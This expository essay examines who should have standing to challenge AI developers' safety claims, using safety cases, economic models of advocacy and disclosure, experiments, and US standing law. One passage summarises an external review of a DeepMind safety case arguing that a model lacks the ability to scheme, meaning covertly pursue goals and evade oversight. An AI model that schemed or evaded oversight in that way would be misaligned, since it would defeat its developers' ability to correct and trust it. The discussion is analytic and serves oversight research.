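# Who Should Be Allowed to Challenge AI Safety Claims: Interested Parties, Disinterested Auditors, or Anyone

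## AI safety claims and what it means to challenge one

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement, made publicly or to a regulator, that the risk from a model is below some level or that a safeguard works. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, make such claims to explain why they think it acceptable to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. Outsiders can rarely check these claims, and the company usually stands to profit if people believe them. This raises the question of who should have the right to contest a safety claim and get an answer. One view gives the right only to people with something to gain or lose, another only to people with no stake, and a third to anyone.

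### Where developers make safety claims

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what protections it will then add. A model report, often called a "system card" or "model card", accompanies a single model and gives its test results. Risk reports are newer and broader. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first under its current policy in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commits to a new risk report every three to six months, each including its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks.

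The most demanding of these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aerospace, nuclear and automotive engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies did, and leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies (Feakins 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues 2024), assurance in industries such as energy and petrochemicals used to mean following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push firms to examine the safety of the whole system, and the safety case developed as an alternative. The developer has the burden of proof, since the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Buhl and colleagues add that there is little empirical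 evidence on whether safety cases work. Some critics think they give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review.

A company's compliance with its own safety framework doesn't show that the framework is adequate. A safety case also has to explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, which makes that explanation more important.

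### The parts of a claim

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to release a chat assistant to anyone who opens a free account, but the assistant might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

The objective is the level of safety that the company says it has reached. In this case, the yearly chance of the assistant enabling an event with 1,000 or more deaths is said to be below one in ten million. (Buhl and colleagues use the same figure in their own sketch.) The argument is that growing the virus takes a laboratory skill that amateurs lack, that the assistant cannot supply this skill, and that its release therefore adds almost nothing to the danger. For evidence, the company asked virologists to write 200 questions about the laboratory work. The assistant answered 30 percent correctly, and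 trained technicians answered 70 percent correctly. The scope is the set of conditions under which all this holds. It covers the text-only assistant on the company's website, with a filter against questions about pathogens on, for one year.

### Three ways to attack a claim

To challenge an AI safety claim is to argue that a specific claim is false or unsupported, to someone who must respond or decide. Because the developer carries the burden of proof, a challenger only has to show that the developer has not established that the assistant is safe, not that the assistant is dangerous.

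The evidence may be wrong. An outsider might ask the assistant the same 200 questions with better-worded prompts and find that it now gets 65 percent right. The outsider would need access to the model and the questions to do this.

The conclusion may not follow from the evidence. A laboratory instructor could accept the 30 percent score but argue that an exam is weak evidence of how well the assistant could coach a beginner through a procedure, correcting each mistake as it happens. An amateur could perhaps also hire someone to do the difficult step. This kind of challenge requires expertise and a copy of the safety case, but no secret information.

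The scope of a safety claim may leave out the real danger. Every sentence in the company's document could be true even if its own engineers use a version of the assistant without the filter, or a thief copies the model. An employee or a customer may know about such problems when a visiting expert does not.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment. In replication testing, assessors rerun a developer's tests. In methodology review, they check whether the tests measure what they should, and in holistic review, they follow the reasoning from results to conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that holistic reviewers, who work from documents, are less able than hands-on testers to find new ways to exploit a system.

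*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used all three lines of attack. In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the document.

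They found no definition of "severe harm" and no clear account of "internal deployment", which might mean deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the document to make any decisions.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the best humans, partly because ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The example is persuasive, though DeepMind could reply that the outage was an accident rather than sabotage. The reviewers' other example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through bad code in 2012, which is below their own $1 billion threshold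 for severe harm.

They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

A challenger can also accept a developer's conclusion but dispute the reasoning behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

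### Standing, access, funding and the power to decide

Standing is the right to bring a challenge and have it answered. It does not depend on being correct, so a person with standing may lose, and someone who has found a fatal flaw may lack it. A standing rule is the test that decides who has standing. Courts have long experience with such rules, but public argument about AI oversight tends to confuse standing with three other things a challenger might want.

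One of them is access to evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so METR could not publish everything it had seen. Barrett and colleagues were free to publish but had no confidential material, and they had little contact with DeepMind beyond one clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. Legal protection is separate from both access and freedom to publish. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favor safe harbors for outside evaluators. These rules shield good-faith testers from legal action but don't oblige anyone to respond to their findings.

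A well-funded evaluator can still be denied access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the government-backed UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Conversely, a customer who finds a failure may have the decisive evidence but no money to develop it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

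The adjudicator has the power to decide, and may be a court, a regulator, a panel or the developer itself. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under the policy's rules on external review, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their disagreements but has no duty to answer them. Employees have something closer to standing on one narrow matter, since Anthropic commits to investigate any report from them that it may have broken the policy.

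A company may respond to a challenge even when the challenger has no right to a response. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) then said that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines set out in an updated review. Anthropic was willing to respond, but a rule on who has standing to challenge a claim is meant for cases where a company is not.

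### Who has an interest

A person has an interest in a challenge if they gain or lose by its outcome. Financial interests are the easiest to see. A short seller, who profits when a company's share price falls, wants the challenge to succeed, while an employee with stock wants it to fail. Rival developers have a competitive interest because they would like to see a competitor's release delayed. People whom the system might injure have a personal interest in avoiding harm. A campaigner can have an ideological interest, based on a conviction that AI development should stop or that the fear of AI is itself the danger. People have a reputational interest if their standing among colleagues depends on the result, such as a researcher who has predicted disaster for years or an auditor who approved the previous model.

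Most challengers have at least one of these interests. The minimum conditions for outside reviewers in Anthropic's policy rule out a financial interest in the company and close personal relationships with its staff, but do not mention rivalry or ideology. The company also says that reviewers should not depend entirely on work from AI developers. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has engaged as an evaluator, earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that METR is not meaningfully independent. Even the review of DeepMind's safety case carries a mild reputational interest, because Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, the review method whose usefulness the paper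 reports.

None of this makes the findings wrong, but it means that "disinterested" will nearly always be a matter of degree and that a rule has to specify which interests count. Personal exposure is an especially awkward case because everybody is an interested party when a claim concerns a catastrophe that could affect the whole population.

### Four candidate rules

Developers today mostly choose their own reviewers, although Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, approve or reject its choice since April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone else may criticize a safety claim in public but has no right to an answer, except through a few legal routes. Four rules could replace this arrangement.

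Under an interested-parties rule, only people who gain or lose by the outcome may file a challenge. Searching for flaws is slow, laborious work; the DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single published document. Someone whose money, business or safety is at risk has a reason to do that work, and also a reason to drop a weak case before it wastes more of their time. The rule would have to define an interest more narrowly than exposure to a catastrophe, because everyone could claim that exposure.

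The argument for hearing only disinterested reviewers is that evidence about frontier models is technical and partly secret, so whoever decides a challenge may be unable to tell a fair account from a slanted one. On this view, it is safer to rely on people with no reason to slant their account, and companies will show confidential material more readily to a few vetted reviewers than to a rival. Anthropic's plan for models that can automate research similarly includes review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party".

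The case for letting anyone challenge a safety claim is that an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow fails no matter who notices, and nobody can know in advance who will. Some of the six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, and they could review it only because the company had published it. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend some form of open review even where part of the evidence must stay confidential.

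A tiered rule for standing gives different people different rights. It might let anyone challenge the published text, reserve confidential evidence for vetted reviewers and guarantee a hearing to people whom the system has already harmed. Anthropic's policy already has tiers for access: the public gets a redacted risk report, ordinary staff get a lightly redacted one, at least 200 employees get the full text, and outside reviewers see everything that the law allows the company to share. Tiers can match each right to what a particular challenge requires. Rerunning a dangerous test requires the model and perhaps secret questions, but spotting a bad inference requires only the document, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify excluding people whose challenges rely on the document alone.

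## How a stake changes what people look for and what they report

A stake can make a challenger search harder and report selectively. Economists have modeled both effects since the 1980s, mostly for courts, lobbyists and company advisers. Their models support both and show when the extra effort is worth the selective reporting.

### The decision to look

Let p be the chance that a search finds a flaw, s the searcher's private gain from exposing it, and c the cost of searching. Someone who cares only about that gain will search if p × s > c. Exposing the flaw is worth S to society, which may differ from s, and the search is worthwhile for society if p × S > c.

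The maker of the imaginary chat assistant from the previous section says the assistant can't help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A university laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that better-worded prompts would disprove this claim. The test would cost $60,000, and success would bring the laboratory perhaps $200,000 in grants and reputation. Its expected gain is $20,000, less than the cost, so it does not run the test. If exposing the flaw is worth $5 million to the public, the expected public gain is $500,000, more than eight times the cost. The laboratory would run the test only if success would bring it more than $600,000.

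A larger stake closes this gap, but it can also lead people to pay for tests that do little for the public. A rival company might gain $2 million from delaying the assistant's release, which makes the same test worth $200,000 to it in expectation. It would pay for the test even if the only flaw to find were a technical slip whose correction was worth $100,000 to the public, so that the expected public gain was only $10,000. People with stakes look for the flaws they would gain most from finding, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

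Stephenson, in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, describes the same mismatch among government officials, whose private reasons to do research may not match society's interest in it. He adds that an institution's designer usually has only a few crude tools, and must use the same tool to get people both to gather information and to use it well. A rule about who has standing to challenge a safety claim is one such tool, so admitting people because they are eager to search also means accepting whatever they do with the results.

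### Why rivals wait for each other

Competitors have both the expertise and the motive to challenge a safety claim, but a successful challenge usually helps all of them, whoever paid for it. Suppose that five rival developers would each gain $300,000 if someone overturned the claim about the chat assistant. If the test costs $60,000 and has a 10% chance of overturning the claim, each developer's expected gain is only $30,000, so none of them runs it, although the five together could expect to gain $150,000.

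At a gain of $700,000 each, any of the five companies would run the test if it were the only possible challenger, because its expected gain of $70,000 exceeds the $60,000 cost. But each would prefer that another company pay. If they decide separately, with no understanding about who goes first, each will test just often enough that the others are indifferent between testing and waiting. A challenge then becomes less likely as more companies have a motive to make one. A lone rival would certainly test, but the chance that anyone tests falls to about 27 percent with two rivals and about 18 percent with five. This assumes that a second test would add nothing to the first.

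A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, but a competitor can ask a court to declare it invalid. *Giving the Federal Circuit a Run for Its Money* (2025) explains that the challenger alone pays for the expensive lawsuit while the whole industry benefits from the result, so each potential challenger has a reason to wait for someone else to sue. Farrell and Shapiro's *Weak Patents* (2005) points to a Supreme Court ruling that strengthens this incentive. Once one challenger has proved a patent invalid, other users can rely on the judgment and stop paying royalties, even if they had agreed to pay them in a license.

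In Farrell and Shapiro's model, a patent owner sets its license terms so that firms would rather accept a license than challenge the patent. This fits the fact that courts decide the validity of very few patents. An AI developer could similarly discourage likely critics from challenging its safety claims by offering them early access or paid work.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges argued in 2004 that the patent owner has a further advantage. *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), a blog post, quotes their conclusion that the incentives are unbalanced both before and during a lawsuit. A firm may stay silent because it expects the owner to punish a failed challenge severely. Once a lawsuit begins, the side with more at stake spends more, and if spending raises the chance of winning, outcomes will favor that side. Farrell and Merges concluded that lawsuits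 cannot replace careful examination before the government grants a patent. Their argument largely applies to safety claims too, because a developer defending a major release keeps the whole benefit of winning, while a challenger shares the benefit with every competitor and with the public.

According to Merges in *Patents, Validity Challenges, and Private Ordering*, the Supreme Court ended a rule in 1969 that had barred license holders from challenging the patents they paid to use, partly because it believed they had uniquely strong reasons to do so. But each license holder still had reason to wait for another to act, since a successful challenge frees all of them. To change that, a successful challenger would need some way to recover part of the cost from its competitors.

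### Why a neutral investigator can cost more

An agency could avoid the waiting problem by hiring a neutral investigator, but Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) showed why this can be expensive.

Suppose a regulator can tighten the limits on a model, loosen them or leave them alone. There may be evidence for tightening and, separately, evidence for loosening. If only one kind turns up, the regulator moves in that direction. If both turn up, they cancel out and the regulator leaves the limits alone, as it would if nothing had turned up. The regulator can't see how hard the investigator worked and can base the investigator's pay only on the decision.

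If the limits stay unchanged, the investigator may have found evidence on both sides or may have done nothing, so a bonus for unchanged limits would reward idleness. But if the regulator pays a bonus only when the limits change, an investigator who has found evidence for tightening them has an incentive to stop searching, because finding evidence for loosening them would lose the bonus.

In a hypothetical case, each search costs $10,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. An investigator who searches one side earns the bonus 30 percent of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 42 percent, the chance that exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds 12 percentage points for another $10,000, so the bonus must be about $83,000 to make it worthwhile. The regulator then pays $35,000 on average for work that costs $20,000.

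The regulator could instead hire two advocates, paying one a bonus only if the limits tighten and the other only if they loosen. An advocate can earn the bonus only by searching, and one who searches earns it 21 percent of the time, when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails. A bonus of about $48,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two advocates together cost the regulator an average of $20,000. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would make the neutral investigator search both sides.

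The result relies heavily on the assumption that the investigator's pay depends on the regulator's decision. If the regulator could pay for each piece of evidence, the investigator would not care whether two pieces cancelled each other out. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts of this kind and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they work as opposed advocates. Real evaluators also care about their reputations and about getting the answer right, and many work for a fixed fee. For them, the model describes only the effort they wouldn't already make out of conscience and professional pride.

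### Believing a claim is wrong and wanting it to be wrong

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search because someone pays them to. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, asked whether disagreement alone could motivate people to search. In their model, a decision maker chooses an action, a, and the best action equals an unknown state of the world, ω. The payoff is −(a − ω)², so the loss grows at an increasing rate as a moves away from ω. For a challenge to a safety claim, ω could be how strict a model's safeguards should be, with zero standing for the adjudicator's initial best guess.

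The challenger has the same payoff, so also wants the right answer, but starts from a different guess. The challenger chooses how much effort to put in, and this sets the probability p of obtaining evidence, which was fixed in the earlier examples. The effort has a personal cost c(p) that rises more and more steeply as p increases. The adjudicator can't observe the effort. The challenger can hide the evidence but can't fake it.

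Say that the challenger's initial guess differs from the adjudicator's by 2, and that seeing the evidence moves everyone halfway from their initial guess toward what it indicates. If both see the evidence, their disagreement shrinks from 2 to 1. Because losses grow with the square of the distance, the challenger values this at 4 − 1 = 3. If the initial difference had been 4, the same evidence would be worth 16 − 4 = 12. Someone who agreed with the adjudicator from the start would have no disagreement to reduce, and would search only for the benefit of a better-informed decision.

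The same disagreement leads the challenger to hide some evidence. Evidence that indicates −2 would move the adjudicator to −1, but the challenger, who starts at 2, would settle at 0. If silence leaves the adjudicator at 0, the challenger says nothing. Evidence that indicates −6 would move the adjudicator to −3 and the challenger to −2. The challenger reports it, because −3 is closer to −2 than 0 is. In this example, the challenger hides moderately unwelcome evidence and discloses evidence strong enough to change the challenger's own mind.

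An adjudicator who understands this will suspect that a silent challenger is hiding evidence, and will lean against them. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect. It gives the challenger another reason to search, because having nothing to report looks suspicious.

A larger difference of opinion therefore produces more search and less disclosure. If effort were fixed, the adjudicator would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing. But when advisers choose how hard to work, Che and Kartik prove that the adjudicator can always do better with an adviser who disagrees at least a little than with a like-minded one. When the disagreement is small, the loss from hidden evidence is tiny compared with the gain in effort. The proof doesn't cover large disagreements, so it supports choosing a skeptical reviewer more strongly than choosing a sworn opponent.

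Che and Kartik get a different result when the adviser has a different preference and would want safeguards stricter than the facts warrant even if everyone knew the facts. The adviser's payoff becomes −(a − ω − b)², where b is the size of the bias. This adviser agrees with the adjudicator about what the evidence is likely to show, and so doesn't expect it to change the adjudicator's mind. If the evidence is public, the bias doesn't make the adviser work harder. If the adviser can hide evidence, the bias makes the adviser work somewhat harder, because the adjudicator still finds silence suspicious, but it also leads to more hiding. For a small bias the two effects are about the same size, and the adjudicator may not benefit. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, the adjudicator did worse as b rose from zero, and did better than with an unbiased adviser only once b passed about 1.4, roughly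 twice the standard deviation of the adjudicator's uncertainty.

In Che and Kartik's model, conviction and profit affect effort differently, though lists of conflicts of interest usually put them side by side. A researcher who sincerely thinks a safety claim is wrong works harder because they expect the evidence to prove it. A company that would merely like the claim to fail has no such expectation. Profit helps most when it favors the same conclusion as belief. Che and Kartik call an adviser with both motives a "zealot" and find that the zealot searches harder than a "skeptic", who has the same bias but doubts that the evidence will support it.

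In the version of the model where both sides can search and all results are public, an adviser with a different opinion works less if given the power to decide, because there is no longer anyone to persuade. The decision maker always does better by keeping that power. So the fact that a challenger works hard is a poor reason to make their verdict binding.

### When opposed parties bring out the truth

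A challenger and a developer can each hide evidence, and a common answer is to have them argue against each other. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied this approach when the parties can withhold information but cannot lie. They found that how well it works depends heavily on who is judging the evidence.

An adjudicator who draws the right conclusions from a developer's silence may not need opposing parties to argue the case. Suppose that a safeguard has an even chance of working, and that the developer has conclusive test results half the time but publishes them only when they are good. If the developer publishes nothing, the adjudicator should lower the chance that the safeguard works from 50 to 33 percent. If the developer has results 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 percent. As it becomes certain that the developer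 has results, silence becomes as damaging as publishing bad ones, so the developer might as well publish.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker reasons well and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. When the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, although sharply opposed interests reduce how much the decision maker has to know. AI safety is closer to the second case, because an adjudicator often doesn't know which tests a developer has run and so can't tell what the developer's silence means.

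Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition under which competition reveals all the relevant information: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Rival developers would fail to meet this condition in one important case, when they rely on the same weak test. Each would like to embarrass the other, but neither would want a regulator to learn that the test is weak. Only a challenger from outside the industry would have a reason to report it. This counts against allowing only competitors to bring challenges, even if competitors search hardest.

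*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1997) makes one of the most favorable cases for letting opposed parties present the evidence. It compares this adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. The adversarial procedure gives strictly better decisions even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's information. The safeguard example helps show why, since a well-informed party helps when it speaks and its silence also reveals more. On this reasoning, the burden of proof belongs on the developer as long as the developer knows the most.

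Shin's comparison leaves out the cost of disclosing or hiding information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) include that cost in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* and find that it can reverse the effect of adding another party. In their model, each party holds separate evidence, which it can conceal but not falsify. If neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, adding a party doesn't change what the others disclose.

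Suppose instead that disclosure has a downside for the developer, perhaps because it must reveal trade secrets to make its case. It will then withhold some mildly favorable evidence, and the adjudicator will judge it more harshly than that evidence deserves. If a challenger can also present evidence, the developer expects that evidence, on average, to move the adjudicator toward the truth, which here means in the developer's favor. Withholding evidence therefore hurts the developer less, so it discloses less. This holds even though the developer and the challenger want opposite outcomes. The lost disclosure can outweigh what the challenger contributes, leaving the adjudicator worse informed than it would have been without a challenger.

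If concealment is the costly choice, the effects reverse. A developer that hides bad evidence is judged more favorably than it deserves, but it can expect a challenger's evidence to correct that judgment. Hiding therefore becomes less attractive, all parties disclose more, and an additional party always helps. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine Honda received in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

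Developers' duty to report becomes more important as more people are allowed to challenge AI safety claims. A regulator can admit more challengers and expect to learn more from everyone if developers face penalties for withholding unfavorable test results. But if disclosure hurts developers and withholding results carries no penalty, more challengers could make developers disclose less.

### When one side searches more than the other

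Parties who never lie can still mislead an adjudicator if one runs more tests than the other and each reports only its best result. In a simple example, every test of a safeguard gives a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, so the true mean is 0.5. Low scores favor the developer and high scores favor the challenger. The challenger runs nine tests and submits the highest score, which averages 0.9. The developer runs one test and submits its score, which averages 0.5. An adjudicator who takes the midpoint gets 0.7 on average. If the developer also runs nine tests and submits the lowest score, that score averages 0.1 and the midpoint averages 0.5.

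This example simplifies the comparison in Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000). Their adversarial court relies on the most favorable evidence from each side, while their inquisitorial court takes the average of a sample. They found that neither regime dominates the other. Consistent with this, when each side runs nine tests in the example above, the midpoint between each side's most favorable score has a standard deviation of about 0.064, compared with 0.068 for the average of all 18 scores. Two biased selections can therefore do as well as a neutral average if both sides search equally hard. The small advantage depends on the scores having firm limits. If rare results could lie very far from the center, as in a bell-shaped distribution, the extremes would vary more and the average would be more reliable.

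An adjudicator who knows that the challenger ran nine tests and the developer ran one can correct the error. The highest of nine scores averages 0.9 even for an ordinary safeguard, so a score of 0.9 is no cause for alarm, and the adjudicator can subtract 0.2 from the midpoint. Without the counts, the adjudicator can't make this correction, and a challenger has little reason to volunteer eight disappointing tests. Requiring both sides to submit every result would solve the problem in this example, because the average of all ten scores is unbiased. The rule would bind developers as much as challengers, since a developer can also run a safety test under several settings and publish only the most reassuring result.

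Narrowing the dispute may also help. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, modeled two opposed parties, one with more at stake, who could look for evidence along several dimensions. They found that restricting the dimensions can improve the decision. A challenge procedure could do this by confining both sides to the claim in dispute, but it would then miss dangers outside that claim.

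Sometimes both sides have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) examines courts that must choose between two interpretations, such as economists' competing price forecasts in merger trials. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, any exaggeration loses to a more accurate rival. Both self-interested parties therefore end up proposing the best interpretation, and the court gets the right answer.

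A court that makes mistakes gives each side a reason to exaggerate, because an exaggerated interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. Froeb and colleagues represent the court's discernment by a number, λ. Suppose one side's interpretation fits the evidence half as well as the other's. It wins half the time when λ is 0, a third of the time when λ is 1, and only about 3 percent of the time when λ is 5. Both sides exaggerate, generally by different amounts, and the court's errors favor the more extreme and less likely account. This bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates. Neither condition is easy to meet for a frontier model that has been in use for a few weeks, so an adjudicator of safety claims would need its own technical staff.

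### What happened in the laboratory

*Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure* (Block, Parker and Dusek, 1998) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment. In the adversarial version, two opposed participants controlled how the facts were developed and presented, and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning, and the two parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that would discredit his own case.

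The result depended on what Mr. Wrong's opponent, "Mr. Right", knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the damaging information, the inquisitorial referee uncovered more of it and decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue to what it contained, the adversarial procedure did better. The right to request information is of little use to a challenger who doesn't know what to ask for. An employee who has heard of a failed safety test has a lead, but most outsiders don't know what a developer is keeping back. When challengers have no lead, the experiment supports using an investigator who can question the developer directly.

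Block and Parker later reexamined the cases where the decisive information never came out. Shin's theory predicted that the adversarial procedure would be more accurate when one party was better informed, but the inquisitorial referees did better. Adversarial referees also tended to split the stake equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model implies. An equal split is a reasonable way to settle a dispute over money, but it makes less sense for a safety claim, where one side may hold that a model is harmless and the other that it could kill thousands of people.

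Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested competition between senders who could lie. They put participants into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker who could not see it guessed whether it was positive or negative. Two senders knew the number. One always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". A sender could misreport the number, but paid more for bigger lies. In some sessions only one sender could report, and in others both did.

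Hearing both senders did not make the decision makers better informed on average. Each sender spent roughly as much on misreporting as a lone sender had, so total spending about doubled, and each sender succeeded in persuading less often. The experiment did not test the main theoretical advantage of opposed parties, which is in searching for information, because both senders received the information for free. Its discouraging results therefore apply only to what parties report.

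Competition worked better in other experiments, where lying was impossible or carried a heavier penalty. In one by Sheth (2021), mentioned by Albertazzi and colleagues, senders could stay silent but not lie. Competition led them to disclose significantly more, and the people who relied on them did better, though some information still stayed hidden. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) fined expert witnesses a fixed sum for each false statement, and found that competition between two experts induced them to tell the truth and improved decisions. The differences between these designs suggest that checking claims matters more than the number of people making them. An adjudicator who can rerun a challenger's test works under conditions close to Sheth's, while one who can only read two conflicting reports is closer to the guessing game with costly lies.

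### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

In all of these models, people who slant the evidence know they are doing it. But an expert may also come to believe the side that pays them. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on American legal procedure, argues that playing an adversarial role shifts people's views of a case toward their own side, including how they interpret the evidence and what they believe happened.

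In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to think the prosecution had hired them and others to think the defense had. The experts scored each offender on standard instruments for judging the risk of further crimes, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the gap can't come from lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them, a common explanation for partisan testimony in real trials.

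A duty to disclose does little against this kind of bias, because a sincere expert has nothing to disclose. Penalties for lying don't apply either, because the expert isn't lying. Reviewers can detect the bias more easily by giving the same material to experts on both sides, or to experts who don't know who is paying, and comparing their scores. This comparison would be useful whether the expert works for a developer or for its critics. Field evidence on auditors shows that clients influence them outside the laboratory too.

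The gap in Murrie's experiment was wider on the instrument that relied more on the expert's judgment. Reviews of AI safety cases also rely heavily on judgment. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to decide whether its stealth tests supported a claim "moderately" or "weakly", and no scoring manual defines the difference.

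## Who has a legal right to contest a safety decision

Courts and agencies can't hear everyone who objects to an official decision, though the models and experiments on biased challengers assume that somebody will listen to the challenge. American federal courts hear only people with an injury of their own. The agency that licenses American nuclear reactors also requires a specific, supported objection, while the European Patent Office considers objections from anyone. As of late 2026, no single one of these rules governs challenges to AI safety claims, and public officials control most of the routes for making them.

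### Injury, cause and remedy

The US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Interior Department before they fund anything that might wipe out a listed species. In 1986 the government stopped applying this duty to projects abroad, and conservation groups sued. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the groups had no standing to sue.

A plaintiff in federal court must show that they have suffered, or soon will suffer, a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and that a ruling in their favor would probably remedy it. This is harder to show for someone who claims that the government has regulated somebody else too lightly, because the injury then depends on what that other party does. Anyone who asked a court to make a regulator tighten an AI developer's safeguards would be in this position.

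The conservation groups relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where American officials were helping with work on the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had gone to Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards near a project funded by American aid. Questioned before the judgment, she said that the country was in a civil war and that she didn't know when she would go back, but it would not be the next year. The Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions do not amount to an imminent injury. It also rejected the argument that anyone who studies an endangered animal, or wants to see one, may sue over a threat to it anywhere in the world.

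The Endangered Species Act allows any person to sue over a violation. In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that people without an injury of their own still can't sue in federal court, because Congress can't turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a private right that federal courts must enforce. If Congress passed a similar law allowing anyone to contest an AI developer's safety claim, the same limit would apply. People without an injury would have to go to an agency or a state court, since the limit comes from Article III of the Constitution, which governs only the federal courts.

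*Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case about voting districts in Tennessee, gives the best-known reason for requiring a personal stake. The Court wrote that a stake assures "concrete adverseness which sharpens the presentation of issues". Economists make a similar argument that people with something to gain search harder. This reasoning fits the wildlife case badly, because the conservation groups had clearly shown their motivation by fighting for years, through two rounds of appeals, before they reached the Supreme Court. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, admitted that it might seem trivial to require the two women to buy plane tickets. A ticket might have given Kelly a legal injury, but it would not have improved her lawyers' arguments.

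### A drug-safety decision that perhaps nobody could contest

In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone, a drug that ends pregnancies, for use up to seven weeks, with three visits to a doctor. In 2016 the agency extended the limit to ten weeks, cut the visits to one and let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug. It also stopped requiring prescribers to report serious complications other than deaths. In 2021 it said it would no longer enforce the requirement for the remaining visit. Four medical associations and several doctors, all opposed to abortion, sued. They won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously ended the case in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) without deciding whether the changes were safe or lawful.

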